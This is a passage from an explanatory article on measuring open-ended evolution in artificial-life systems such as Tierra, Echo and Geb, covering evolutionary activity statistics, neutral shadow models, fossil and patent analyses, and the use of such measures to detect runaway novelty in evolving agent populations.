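# Measuring open-endedness and detecting runaway novelty in evolving systems

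## What open-ended evolution is and why anyone would measure it

Open-ended evolution is evolution that keeps producing new adaptations, and on most accounts growing complexity, without settling into a stable state. The term belongs to artificial life, a field that studies living processes by building imitations of them, mostly in software. Life on Earth began with microscopic organisms and has since produced forests and animal societies, and biologists know of no reason to think it has finished. The evolving systems that people build, however, tend to produce a burst of new forms and then stall. Researchers have spent more than thirty years trying to explain this difference, and part of their work has been to measure it.

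The phrase "open-ended evolution" dates from the 1990s. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (2024) traces it from papers by Kristian Lindgren and Thomas Ray to a list of grand challenges for artificial life in 2000. Many writers have since shortened it to "open-endedness" to include technology, culture and machine learning. There is still no settled definition. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) surveys the earlier attempts and finds none of them rigorous.

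### The vocabulary of evolution, in one example

Ray's system, Tierra, is small enough to show how evolution works. It is a simulated computer whose memory holds short programs that copy themselves. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray started each run with a single hand-written program of 80 instructions that could only copy itself. Each copy inherits its parent's instructions. Variation comes from copying errors, since the system flips about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. The memory has room for only a few hundred programs, so once it is 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts deleting them, generally beginning with the oldest and most error-prone. Selection occurs because programs that copy themselves quickly and with few errors leave more descendants before the reaper deletes them.

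A program's genotype is its exact sequence of instructions. Its phenotype is what it does when it runs, such as how long it takes to copy itself. Fitness is the number of offspring a genotype tends to leave in a given environment, and a lineage is a program together with its descendants.

One mutation in Tierra shows why "in given surroundings" matters. Instruction 42 of the ancestor is part of a label marking where the copying routine begins. Flipping one bit there turns the label into the one that marks the end of the program. The mutant then measures its own length as 45 instructions and produces a daughter of that size, which lacks the copying routine. The daughter cannot reproduce alone, but Tierra lets programs run each other's code, though not overwrite it, so it can reproduce among 80-instruction neighbours by running their copying routine. It is a parasite, and Ray typically saw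 parasites within the first few million executed instructions of a run. Programs of 79 instructions then evolved some resistance, and a 51-instruction parasite overcame it. Later programs captured the parasites' processor time and used it to copy themselves, though Ray had written none of these behaviours into the ancestor.

Many mutations make no difference to how well a program copies itself. Such a mutant may vanish or take over the whole memory by luck alone, which is called drift. Drift matters for measurement because it would steadily add to a simple count of new genotypes, even with nothing else producing them.

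Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, describe an evolving system as a population of components that are born, live and die, each shaped largely by inherited traits. The components need not be programs or organisms. The term is deliberately vague and can mean a gene, a genotype or a whole taxonomic family, depending on what the researcher decides to count.

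### Why artificial systems seem to stall

Four systems come up again and again in this literature:

- Tierra is the simulated computer just described, in which self-copying programs compete for memory and processor time.
- Avida is a later relative in which each self-copying program occupies a cell of a grid, and experimenters can reward programs with extra processor time for solving computational problems.
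- Echo, built by John Holland, contains agents made from strings of letters that gather resources and fight, trade or mate according to how their strings match.
- Geb, built by Alastair Channon, is a grid world of agents with evolved neural networks, where all selection comes from the agents mating with and killing one another.

Tierra produced novelty early on, but Taylor, Bedau and colleagues note in *Open-Ended Evolution*, the report of a 2015 workshop at York, that each run eventually reached a state in which only neutral variants appeared. *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* says that both Tierra and Avida start with a rich diversity "yet ultimately peter out".

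Both verdicts need qualification. In Ray's longest runs, programs of about 80 instructions dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. Within another one or two million executed instructions, the population shifted to genomes of roughly 400 to 800 instructions. Someone who had stopped watching before the shift would have concluded that evolution had stalled. Taylor and colleagues also mention early Avida results in which fitness kept rising with no visible ceiling in the default environment, so whether a system has stalled depends partly on which quantity one measures.

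Artificial systems still compare poorly with nature. In the best-known laboratory study of evolution, twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* have evolved separately for more than 60,000 generations, and the curve that best fits their rising fitness has no upper limit. Bedau and colleagues compared Echo with the fossil record and found unbounded growth in adaptive activity only in the fossils. They suspected that all other artificial systems of the time lacked it too. Channon (2006) reported the first exception, Geb, in *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents*. In *A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution*, Channon (2024) could still name no other self-contained artificial system that had passed the stricter version of the test.

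In *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, de Pinho and Sinapayen (2026) ran a simulated world of predators and prey 20 times, for two million time steps each. Eight runs passed the first, easier test of open-endedness, and none passed the stricter one. They also write that no artificial life system seems to have reached the open-endedness of Earth's biosphere.

Nobody has proved that the biosphere is open-ended. At York, Guillaume Beslon of the Université de Lyon argued that it probably cannot be open-ended in one important respect. Larger, more complex organisms live in smaller populations, where a beneficial mutation is less likely to spread, so each new level of complexity should be harder to evolve than the last.

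### The hallmarks of open-ended evolution

Participants at the York workshop gave up on finding a single definition. Taylor and colleagues concluded that several kinds of open-ended evolution are worth studying, and that researchers should separate hallmarks from mechanisms. A hallmark is something an observer can see, such as new adaptations continuing to appear, while a mechanism is a proposed cause, such as a large population or a vast space of possible genotypes. The distinction has held up well. Channon, Bedau and colleagues (2024), in *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution*, report considerable agreement about hallmarks and less about their causes.

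The workshop's list of hallmarks became known as the York categories. After a later workshop in Tokyo, *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (Packard, Bedau and colleagues, 2019) regrouped them into four Tokyo categories. Every category describes something ongoing, so a single new adaptation or major transition does not count as open-ended evolution.

| York category | Hallmark | Tokyo category |
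|---|---|---|
| 1(a) | New adaptations | 1: interesting new kinds of entities and interactions |
| 1(b) | New kinds of entities | 1 |
| 1(c) | Major transitions | 3: major transitions |
| 1(d) | Evolution of evolvability | 2: evolution of evolvability |
| 2(a) | Growing complexity of entities | 1 |
| 2(b) | Growing complexity of interactions | 1 |
| (none) | Shifts in meaning | 4: semantic evolution |

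In a major transition, things that used to reproduce separately become so dependent on each other that they reproduce only as parts of a larger whole, and the wholes then form an evolving population of their own. Evolvability, the capacity to evolve adaptively, can itself change. For example, if a program's genome includes the rules by which it mutates, evolution can alter those rules. Semantic evolution was added to the list because of studies of human systems. On one photo-sharing site, for example, users kept combining tags in ways that gave the tags new meanings.

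Packard and colleagues merged the York entries because they overlapped. A new kind of entity often exists because of a new adaptation, and it may be more complex as well, so one event could fall under three headings. The merged version relies on the word "interesting", which they concede is vague and subjective. They could not simply drop the word, because Arend Hintze had built a very simple model that generates new entities for ever, all of them statistically much alike, and few people would call that open-ended evolution. One way to address the subjectivity is to use an algorithm to decide what is interesting. In a study of patents, Bedau and colleagues counted a new cluster of technologies as interesting if it was statistically distinct enough for a learning program to detect.

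Researchers disagree about whether growing complexity belongs in the definition of open-ended evolution. Channon argued at York that it should be left out, because if open-ended evolution includes growing complexity by definition, nobody can ask whether one causes the other. Wolfgang Banzhaf thought unbounded novelty was enough, since a finite universe cannot support endless new levels of complexity. But novelty alone is too easy to produce. In Channon's example, strings of bits can vary in length and selection favours the longer ones, so new adaptations keep arriving forever. Channon therefore also requires adaptive success to accumulate, though the lengthening strings could arguably appear to meet that requirement for a while. This is one reason most measures track several quantities.

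### A matter of degree, or yes and no

Bedau and colleagues treated open-endedness as something a system either has or lacks. They sorted evolving systems into three classes by whether adaptive activity was absent, bounded or unbounded, and counted only the last class as open-ended. They classified each run separately, and allowed that the same system might fall into different classes when studied at the level of genes and at the level of whole organisms.

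*Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2016) gives the yes-or-no view a mathematical form. It represents the successive states of a system as numbers n₀, n₁, n₂ and so on, with C(n) as the complexity of a state. The sequence shows strong open-ended evolution if for every state nᵢ there is some state nⱼ with C(nᵢ) < C(nⱼ), and if complexity never drops significantly along the way. A weaker version allows such drops. Both are properties of an infinite sequence, but every real run is finite. As Taylor and colleagues point out, no finite run can establish that a measured quantity is unbounded.

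Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues write in *The MODES Toolbox* that open-endedness is "likely better thought of as a continuum than as a binary", and that most efforts to label systems one way or the other have been unproductive. They add that it is fairly easy to build a system that reaches the top class without being what researchers want. Maley did this in *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution* (1999) with a series of toy models that eventually achieved unbounded activity. Maley found the success underwhelming and concluded that open-endedness must involve more than the test measured.

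The scale seems better for most practical work because a researcher can change one setting and see whether anything improved. The classes still have some appeal, since the gap between Echo and the fossil record did look like a difference in kind.

### Two reasons to measure

Scientists want a measure of open-endedness so that they can tell when they have achieved more of it. Dolson and colleagues write that biologists would get fast experiments on rich evolutionary processes, engineers could evolve solutions to harder problems, and artificial life researchers would learn what their systems lack compared with nature. All three groups want a higher reading, and getting it after the run has ended does no harm.

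An operator who sets up a population of AI agents and leaves it to develop has a different need: early warning of runaway novelty. This is the continuing production of capabilities or behaviours outside the run's intended scope, which is the range of behaviours the operator has in mind and has prepared for. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes such a system, in which agents driven by language models shape their own activity without preset objectives.

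The worry dates from the start of the field. Ray ran Tierra's programs on a simulated computer, where they are only data, partly because self-copying code that evolved on real machines might turn into a virus or worm that was hard to eradicate.

A measure that suits the scientist may serve the operator badly. Tierra's runs ended in stasis, so they fail the scientist's test. Yet parasites appeared early, and although Ray was hoping for surprises, an operator who had prepared only for self-sufficient 80-instruction copiers would have been outside their intended scope almost at once. The bit strings that grow longer forever are the opposite case, because they are unbounded in a trivial sense but never unexpected.

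### Choices that every measure involves

Anyone who builds a measure, for either purpose, must decide what to count. De Pinho and Sinapayen counted single inherited values, such as a speed of 3, and grant that counting individuals or species might have changed their result. David Ackley raised a deeper objection at York, that a measure cannot detect a major transition if the researcher fixes the components beforehand, because the new wholes are not on the list. The patent study avoided this problem by letting an algorithm learn the components as the data came in. The problem is acute for an operator, because the capability that most needs a warning may be one that nobody thought to list.

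The next choice is how to remove the effect of chance. Evolutionary activity statistics, which count how long components persist, usually use a neutral shadow. This is a parallel run with the same births, deaths and mutation rates but with random selection. The MODES toolbox offers a persistence filter, which counts a component only if it still has descendants a set number of generations later. Bedau and colleagues used neither method for fossils, reasoning that a badly adapted family would probably have died out before it left any trace.

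Researchers then have to judge whether the trend is bounded. De Pinho and Sinapayen judged their curves by eye. On the easier check, they called eight runs unbounded, four bounded and eight unclear, and they say a more systematic method would be better. Taylor and colleagues recommend fitting mathematical functions to the data and checking whether the best fit has an upper bound. They also suggest a more modest claim, that a quantity kept rising up to a stated time.

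## Counting how long innovations persist: evolutionary activity statistics

Because drift inflates any count of new variants, Bedau and Packard (1992), in *Measurement of Evolutionary Activity, Teleology, and Life*, tracked what happens to variants after they appear. Useful genes tend to stay in the population and in use, while useless ones mostly disappear. A researcher can therefore give each gene a counter that increases while the gene is in use, and treat a high count as a sign that selection has kept the gene.

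They tested the idea in a simulated world of "strategic bugs" that search a 128 by 128 grid for food. A bug senses the amount of food at five nearby sites, each on a four-level scale, so it can encounter 4⁵ = 1,024 different situations. It has one gene for each situation, which sets how far and in what direction it moves. Each time a bug acts on a gene, that gene's counter goes up by one. Offspring inherit the count along with the gene, and a mutation resets it to zero, so the counter records a gene's total use along a lineage. Use is good evidence of value here because moving consumes food, so bugs that kept acting on a bad gene would tend to starve, and the gene would die out with them.

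When Bedau and Packard plotted the readings over time, most genes stayed near zero, while a few clusters climbed steadily. They named these clusters activity waves. They then picked a threshold reading u₀ by eye, in this case 75, above which almost every gene belonged to a wave, and defined evolutionary activity as

A(t) = −∂P(t, u)/∂u, taken at u = u₀,

where P(t, u) is the share of genes with a reading of at least u. In plain terms, A(t) is the density of genes at the threshold, and it peaks each time a wave passes. If the population stops absorbing useful new genes, A(t) falls to zero. The exact threshold matters little, according to Bedau and Packard, provided it is high enough for most useless genes to disappear before they reach it.

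The choice of what to count matters much more. If selection favours new combinations of old genes, counting single genes will miss it, because each gene may stay as common as before. Conversely, counting individual letters of DNA could record plenty of activity in stretches that do nothing for the organism.

### Four statistics from one set of counters

Bedau and colleagues wanted a counter that would let them compare simulations with the fossil record. They chose age because it requires only a record of when each component was present, whereas nobody can observe how often a fossil animal used a particular gene. A component gains one unit for every time step in which it exists, on the reasoning that better-adapted components last longer, other things being equal. *Quantifying the Extent and Intensity of Adaptive Evolution* (Bedau, 1999) also allows other counters, such as a component's concentration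 in the population or how much organisms use it, where those follow adaptive value more closely.

In symbols, Δᵢ(t) is 1 if component i exists at time t and 0 if it does not. The component's activity is the running sum of these increments:

aᵢ(t) = Δᵢ(0) + Δᵢ(1) + … + Δᵢ(t) if i exists at time t, and 0 otherwise.

The words "and 0 otherwise" are a repair by Channon. In the 1998 formula as printed, an extinct component keeps its last reading for ever and so goes on counting as present, which Bedau and colleagues clearly did not intend. Four statistics follow from the counters:

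- Diversity is the number of components present: D(t) = #{i : aᵢ(t) > 0}.
- Total activity is the sum of the counters: A_cum(t) = Σᵢ aᵢ(t).
- Mean activity is the total per component: Ā_cum(t) = A_cum(t) / D(t).
- New activity adds up only those counters that lie in a window from a₀ to a₁, and divides by diversity: A_new(t) = (1/D(t)) × Σ aᵢ(t), over all i with a₀ ≤ aᵢ(t) ≤ a₁.

The window between a₀ and a₁ is meant to catch components that have only just lasted long enough to look useful. A component with activity below a₀ could easily have lasted by luck, and one with activity above a₁ succeeded earlier.

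Suppose component A is present at steps 1 to 5 and then dies out. B appears at step 2 and C at step 4, and both survive. The window for new activity runs from 2 to 3.

| Step | A | B | C | Diversity | Total activity | Mean activity | New activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | – | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | – | 2 | 3 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | – | 2 | 5 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
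| 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 2.67 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 11 | 3.67 | 0.67 |
| 6 | – | 5 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 4.00 | 1.50 |

At step 5 the counters are 5, 4 and 2. Diversity is 3, total activity is 11, and mean activity is 11/3, or about 3.67. Only C is in the window, so new activity is 2/3.

At step 6, the loss of A lowers total activity to 8, but mean activity rises to 4 because the surviving components have aged. In a population where no component ever appears or disappears, mean activity rises by one every step indefinitely, even though nothing is evolving. A rising mean is therefore not evidence of adaptation unless there is something to compare it with.

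The example also shows why one statistic is not enough. If B and C continued alone, new activity would be zero from step 7 onwards, while total activity would keep rising by two units a step. In the 1999 paper, Bedau describes total and mean activity as measures of the extent of adaptive evolution, or how much adaptive structure has built up. He describes new activity as a measure of its intensity, or the rate at which new structure arrives. New activity can also be high while total activity stays low, if a system keeps producing adaptations and losing them soon afterwards.

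### A version of Echo without selection

Even a useless genotype lasts for some time before it disappears. To estimate how long a genotype would last by chance alone, Bedau and colleagues gave each run of Echo, Holland's model of agents that fight and trade, a neutral shadow. Each individual in the shadow consists only of a genotype, which is just a label, and the times at which it was born, reproduced and died. These individuals have no location, eat nothing and never meet.

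Whenever an agent is born in Echo, the program picks a shadow creature uniformly at random and copies it. The copy keeps its parent's label unless a mutation, which occurs at the same rate as in Echo, gives it a new, unique label. Whenever an agent dies in Echo, the program deletes a shadow creature at random. Events in the shadow never affect Echo. Only luck can make a genotype last a long time in the shadow.

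The shadow is not entirely free of selection, because adaptation influences how many agents are born and die in Echo, and the shadow copies those events. Bedau and colleagues regard this link as weak, since it cannot favour one shadow genotype over another. (Channon later found a more serious problem, which is that the shadow drifts away from the population it is supposed to mirror, and dealt with it by resetting the shadow.)

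The shadow has two uses, the first of which is to set the window for new activity. Bedau and colleagues pooled all the counter readings from a whole run and worked out what fraction fell at each activity value, once for Echo and once for the shadow. Selection weeds out badly adapted genotypes early and preserves good ones, so Echo had relatively fewer low readings and more high ones. The two curves cross at an activity value a′, where a reading is as likely to have come from one distribution as from the other. If the curves cross more than once, the lowest crossing counts. The window extends a little way to each side:

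a₀ = a′ − 0.05 × (a_max − a′) and a₁ = a′ + 0.05 × (a_max − a′),

where a_max is the highest reading in either distribution. In one typical run of five million time steps, the curves crossed at 210,000, and the window ran from 170,000 to 250,000.

This cut-off is lenient, because at a′ the evidence is evenly balanced between selection and luck, and readings in the lower half of the window are more typical of the shadow than of Echo. Channon sets a stricter standard, in which a₀ should be high enough to screen out most non-adaptive activity and a₁ low enough that a good proportion of readings lie above it.

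Bedau and colleagues also subtracted the shadow's new and mean activity from Echo's. For example, if the three components in the table above had a shadow with a mean activity of 3 at step 5, the normalised mean would be 0.67. A negligible or negative result counts as no adaptive activity. Bedau and colleagues did not subtract diversity, and the shadow often has more genotypes than Echo because random selection does not concentrate the population on a few good ones.

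### What Echo did

Bedau and colleagues varied three of Echo's settings over their whole workable range. The mutation rate per genome position ran from 0 to 1. The interaction probability, also from 0 to 1, sets how often nearby agents fight, trade or mate. The metabolic tax, from 0 to 0.45, sets the resources that agents lose by staying alive. The researchers treated whole genotypes as the components and gave each world a single site.

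With almost no mutation, one genotype at a time filled the world. Its counter rose by one per step, and so did the counter in the shadow. This rise is the ageing effect from the worked example, and subtracting the shadow removed all of it. With a mutation rate close to 1, nearly every child had a unique genotype, so a good genotype could not spread and Echo again looked just like its shadow.

Between these extremes, the outcome depended on the other two settings, interaction probability and tax. In a run with a mutation rate of 0.01, an interaction probability of 0.05 and a tax of 0.01, new activity was zero and mean activity was about the same as in the shadow. Agents in this run seldom interacted and lost little to the tax, so selection was presumably weak. Adaptive activity appeared when the interaction probability was at least 0.5 and the tax was between 0.15 and 0.4, with new and mean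 activity well above the shadow's. However, diversity levelled off in every run that Bedau and colleagues examined.

Mutation has a similar effect in Ecolab, a mathematically simple model of an evolving ecology, as it does in Echo. Standish's *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* applied the same statistics to Ecolab and found that it came closest to the biosphere's class at intermediate mutation rates. It fell into lower classes when mutation was switched off or when the mutation rate passed an error threshold, beyond which copying errors destroy good genotypes faster than selection can preserve them.

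### What the fossils did

Bedau and colleagues used two fossil catalogues to study the biosphere. Michael Benton's covers 7,111 families from all kingdoms of life, and Jack Sepkoski's covers 3,358 families of marine animals. Both list the geological stage or epoch in which each family first and last appears. Since some of these intervals are a thousand times longer than others, they converted them into millions of years. They would have preferred to study species, but the records for families are much more complete, and earlier work by Sepkoski suggested that the main trends are visible in family data over periods of five million years or more. They began with the Cambrian because older fossils are too scarce.

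Bedau and colleagues had no neutral shadow model for the fossil data. They took any appearance in the record as a sign of adaptive value, so they set the window for new activity at the very bottom of the distribution. The results clearly show mass extinctions, including those that ended the Permian and the age of the dinosaurs. Over the whole period, though, diversity kept growing, new activity stayed positive and mean activity remained bounded.

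The runs and the fossils fell into three classes. "Unbounded" here means, roughly, that a quantity keeps growing at least in proportion to time.

| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Where Bedau and colleagues found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Bounded | Zero | Zero | Echo with mutation near 0 or near 1; Echo with very low interaction and tax; every neutral shadow |
| Bounded | Bounded | Positive | Bounded | Echo with mutation from 0.0001 to 0.1, interaction from 0.5 to 1 and tax from 0.15 to 0.4 |
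| Unbounded | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded | The fossil record since the Cambrian |

Total activity is diversity multiplied by mean activity, so it can grow without limit if either does. This is why mean activity can be bounded in the unbounded class. In the fossil record, the growth came from rising diversity. New families kept arriving with low counts, which held the mean down while the total rose. Bedau and colleagues mention in a footnote that unbounded mean activity would also qualify, but they had never seen it. Channon adds it to the table as a second route into the unbounded class, and unbounded growth in both as a third. This mattered later because Channon's own system, Geb, caps diversity.

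Bedau, Snyder and colleagues (1998), in *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems*, compared two artificial systems with the fossil record. Total activity showed a lasting upward trend in the fossil record but not in either simulation.

### How much the fossil result proves

The contrast between Echo and the fossil record rests on diversity alone. Echo could show new activity and lasting adaptations at the right settings, but its diversity stopped rising, while the fossil record's continued to rise. Only Echo's activity was corrected by subtracting a neutral shadow, but this can't explain the contrast because the correction isn't applied to diversity.

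A bias in the fossil record could explain part of the rise in known families that put the biosphere in the top class. Recent fossils are more plentiful than old ones, a bias palaeontologists call the pull of the present. It would make the number of known families rise towards the present day even if the true number had stayed level. Bedau and colleagues acknowledge the bias and leave the question of how much it affects their classification to future work.

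Echo probably had little chance of passing. Its single site received a fixed amount of resources at each time step, and every genotype needs at least one living agent to carry it, so diversity had to level off eventually. The Earth is finite too, but its number of taxonomic families had evidently not reached a comparable limit. A family is also a much larger unit than a genotype, since it includes many species and vast numbers of genotypes. Grouping Echo's genotypes into families might have changed the results, but it is hard to see how it would have made diversity grow forever.

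The fossil result may still be right. The biosphere would fall into the bounded class only if the rise in diversity were mostly an artefact, and whether it is cannot be determined from the 1998 data.

### A class for systems that have stopped

The three classes have no obvious place for a system that evolves something useful, keeps it, and then produces nothing more. Such a system would show bounded diversity, no new activity, and mean activity that rises without limit as the old components age. Bedau and colleagues knew of this pattern, and some systems seemed to show it. In their experience, though, any such system turned out to belong to one of the three classes once it had run long enough and they had compared it with a suitable neutral model.

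Later versions of the scheme add a fourth class, called "uncreative" here. Bedau (2004), in *Artificial life illuminates human hyper-creativity*, places it second from the bottom. In the lowest class, evolution creates no adaptations. In an uncreative system, it has created some but is no longer creating new ones. Bounded systems continually create new adaptations without increasing the total amount of adaptive structure. Unbounded systems also create them continually, and the total keeps growing.

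The insertion makes the older papers confusing to read, because "class 3" meant unbounded in 1998 but only bounded in papers from 2004. Standish's results for Ecolab also use a numbering that puts the biosphere in class 4, so calling Ecolab's behaviour at intermediate mutation rates "class 3" does not mean that it matched the fossil record.

Channon does not use the extra class and puts every system with zero new activity into the lowest one, reasoning that such systems have no significant new components. This is reasonable for finding open-ended evolution, since a system that has stopped is of no interest whatever its history. It is less helpful to an operator, because an uncreative run still contains whatever evolved before it stalled and may be harmful, while a run that has never evolved anything is harmless.

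### Patents as an evolving population

The formulas don't require the components to be alive. In 1992, Bedau and Packard suggested using counters to track how often people use a mathematical theorem to prove another, or how often they cite a scientific article. They also considered tracking memes, the units of culture that Richard Dawkins proposed by analogy with genes, but this would require a way to identify them.

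Patents are a convenient case because the law requires each one to cite the earlier inventions on which it depends. Buchanan, Packard and Bedau, in *Darwinian evolution of culture as reflected in patent records*, analysed more than three million US patents issued from 1976 to 2009. They treated a patent as reproducing whenever a new patent cited it. Its activity at time t is then the sum of its citations so far:

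C(p, t) = Σ f(p, p′), over all patents p′ issued up to time t that cite p.

In the simplest version, f is 1, so every citation counts equally. This counter measures use rather than age, so it is closer to the original method for the strategic bugs than to the 1998 method.

The shadow worked much as it did for Echo. Each real patent had a shadow patent that made the same number of citations at the same time, but to earlier patents drawn at random. The most cited real patents received orders of magnitude more citations than any shadow patent. Buchanan and colleagues conclude that those patents succeeded because of their content and that natural selection shapes technology. The ten most cited patents each concerned one of three inventions: inkjet printing, the polymerase chain reaction (PCR, a method for copying DNA) or stents, the tubes that hold blocked arteries open.

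They then changed f to see whether quirks of the patent system had produced this result. The average number of citations per patent had tripled over the period, so one version gave citations less weight when they were plentiful. Another corrected for fields of technology in which patents tend to cite more. A third counted a citation between two patents with the same owner as a quarter of a citation, which changed the ranking dramatically. Canon owned most of the leading inkjet patents, and its later patents cited its earlier ones heavily, so inkjet patents dropped down the list while stent patents rose. The same three inventions stayed prominent under every version.

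The last variation tested why these patents did so well. Buchanan and colleagues suspected that the most successful patents were "door-opening" technologies, which make many different kinds of further invention possible. Inkjet printing, for example, places tiny amounts of material very precisely, and people have used it to print skin cells, DNA and metals. Patent examiners classify inventions in a hierarchy of five levels. Each citation was given a weight of 1 + 2ᵈ, where d is the number of levels, counting from the finest, at which the two patents differ. A citation from a patent in the same finest category counted 2, and one from an entirely different branch counted 33. Inkjet and PCR patents remained at the top, as the idea predicts. The evidence for stents is weaker, because none of the twenty leading patents under this weighting is recognisably a stent patent.

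The comparison with random citation shows that citations are very far from random, but it leaves open how much of the gap is due to selection for useful content. Inventors do not search all earlier patents with equal care. If they are more likely to notice a patent that others have already cited, a few patents will gain far more citations than the rest through early luck, and a shadow that cites uniformly at random will never reproduce this. A better shadow would include this tendency and leave out only the merit of the invention.

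### Culture and the question of unbounded growth

The patent study did not assign technology to one of the classes, and doing so would be difficult. Bedau and Packard had already noticed that no scientific article in a citation index ever "dies", and the same is true of a patent in a database. Once a patent has been cited, its counter stays above zero. Diversity can then only go up, so a growing archive could be classed as unbounded merely because nothing is ever removed from it. One remedy would be to count a patent as present only while new patents continue to cite it.

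Borg, Buskell and colleagues (2022), in *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution*, nevertheless regard the 1998 test as the best available method for deciding whether a system is unbounded, although they note that few people use it. They want researchers to apply it to the many existing records of human and animal culture. They think that only human culture is open-ended, and that it became so within the last few million years. A chimpanzee community can pick up many separate habits, such as fishing for termites with blades of grass, but seems to build little on them.

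Borg and colleagues also point out that culture can grow "tall", when people improve one tradition step by step, or "wide", when they start new ones. In their example, a group that catches fish by hitting them with a stick may sharpen the stick, lengthen it into a spear and add a stone tip. Other groups may poison the water or trap fish in a tidal pool. The statistics don't separate these cases, because each lasting invention adds to new activity in the same way, whether it extends an old tradition, begins another or combines two. Borg and colleagues want to refine the test to distinguish these kinds of growth, because the order in which they appear might reveal how a bounded culture becomes unbounded.

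## Correcting activity for chance, and the artificial system that passed the test

Geb's diversity is limited, as Echo's was, so Geb could reach the unbounded class only if its mean activity kept growing.

### How Geb works

Geb's world is a 20-by-20 grid whose opposite edges join. Each square holds at most one agent, so the population never exceeds 400. An agent can turn left or right, move forward, or kill or mate with the agent in front of it. A small neural network controls these actions and takes its inputs from the networks of nearby agents.

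An agent leaves descendants by mating before another agent kills it or a newborn takes its square. There is no food and no score. When some agents get better at killing, the world becomes more dangerous for the others.

An agent's neural network grows during its life. The genome is a string of bits that the program reads as a list of growth rules. Each rule applies to one kind of neuron and specifies what replaces it and how to link the replacements. Every run begins with 400 agents whose genome is the single bit 0. When two agents mate, the program cuts their genomes at points one bit apart and joins the pieces, so a child's genome can be longer than its parents'. It then flips one bit at random.

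In every run, the first dominant species consisted of agents that turned in circles while trying to kill and mate at the same time. Their networks took one another's outputs as inputs, which kept the whole group moving. In the run Channon describes in most detail, "rebel" agents then evolved inputs that responded to those outputs. They could turn to face a circling agent and hold their direction while trying to kill it and reproduce.

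### The first pass, in 2001

Channon's components were the growth rules that agents used, excluding the parts of a rule that often mutate harmlessly. Whole genomes would have made poor components, because they keep changing length and much of their content has no effect. A network can have at most 20 neurons, which limits how many rules can be in use at once.

In *Passing the ALife test* (2001), Channon reported 20 runs, each with an ordinary neutral shadow. Recording every component at every time step would have taken too long, so the program took a snapshot every 1,000 steps. It also ignored any component missing from the previous snapshot. A typical run lasted six million time steps and included more than 580 million births.

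The method that Bedau and colleagues used for Echo would have centred the window for new activity on about 142,000 time steps. But by the end of the run, components in the shadow often lasted that long by chance, so Channon raised the window to between 280,000 and 320,000. In the last million steps, less than 3.5% of the shadow's readings were above the window's lower limit, while about 27% of Geb's were above its upper limit.

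New activity was positive even with this stricter window. Total and mean activity rose much faster in Geb than in its shadow, and diversity levelled off as expected. These results put Geb in the unbounded class.

In two of the 20 runs the population nearly died out, and in a third it stagnated when its only species stopped reproducing. When Channon put a few agents from other runs into the stagnant world, they quickly displaced the residents. Channon blames all three failures on the small population, which has room for only one or two species at a time.

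### Two faults in the test

Channon did not treat the result as conclusive and looked for weaknesses in the test. The more serious weakness is that the shadow begins as a copy of the real population but soon stops resembling it. After millions of steps, Geb contains rules that selection has preserved, along with many close variants of them, while the shadow contains whatever random breeding has left. A mutation in Geb is then more likely to produce another successful rule than a mutation in the shadow is. By this stage, the shadow shows the effect of random selection on a population very different from Geb's.

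The other weakness is the use of mean activity. Suppose one component of a three-component system survives forever, while the other two are replaced every few steps. After 1,000 steps, the counters might read 1,000, 3 and 2. The mean is 335 and will keep rising, although most components never accumulate much activity. The median, or middle value, is 3 and will stay about there. Channon therefore argues that a system with bounded diversity should have to show unbounded median activity.

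Geb did not clearly meet this requirement at first. Median activity kept growing in both Geb and the shadow, and in 2001 Channon thought the difference between them appeared to be bounded. In the 2006 paper, he drew no firm conclusion from the same experiments. The question remained open because the comparison still depended on a shadow that had drifted away from Geb.

### Resetting the shadow

The repaired test repeats the following cycle throughout a run:

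1. The program makes the shadow an exact copy of Geb's current population, including its activity history.
2. Both populations run for 1,000 time steps, with selection still random in the shadow.
3. The program takes a snapshot of both populations and compares them one component at a time. A component gains a unit of activity if only Geb still contains it and loses a unit if only the shadow does. If both contain it, its activity stays the same.

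In symbols, let rᵢ(t) be 1 if component i is in the real run at snapshot t and 0 if it is not, and let sᵢ(t) be the same for the shadow. The normalised activity of the component is

aᵢᴺ(t) = [rᵢ(0) − sᵢ(0)] + [rᵢ(1) − sᵢ(1)] + … + [rᵢ(t) − sᵢ(t)]

if the component is in the real run at t, and 0 otherwise.

The subtraction has to be done component by component. Channon first tried comparing total, mean and median activity for the shadow as a whole with Geb's. This didn't work, because a shadow that keeps receiving Geb's components also receives their growing activity. The shadow's mean and median activity even rose between resets, since random selection tended to lose the less active components first.

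The example from the previous section illustrates the correction. At step 5, components A, B and C had been present for 5, 4 and 2 steps. Suppose the shadow, with its repeated resets, contained them for 4, 1 and 2 of those steps.

| Component | Steps in the real run | Steps in the shadow | Normalised activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Total activity falls from 11 to 4, the mean from 3.67 to 1.33 and the median from 4 to 1. The ranking of the components also changes. A is the oldest, but it would have survived almost as long by chance. The evidence for adaptation is strongest for B, because it kept dying out under random selection but persisted in the real run. There is no evidence that C is useful.

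The time between resets has to be long enough for random selection to make a difference. At the birth rate in the 2001 experiments, about 97,000 agents were born in Geb every 1,000 steps, enough to replace a full population of 400 about 240 times. The shadow often lost even its most active components in this time, which Channon takes as confirmation that the interval was suitable.

### Deciding what counts as new

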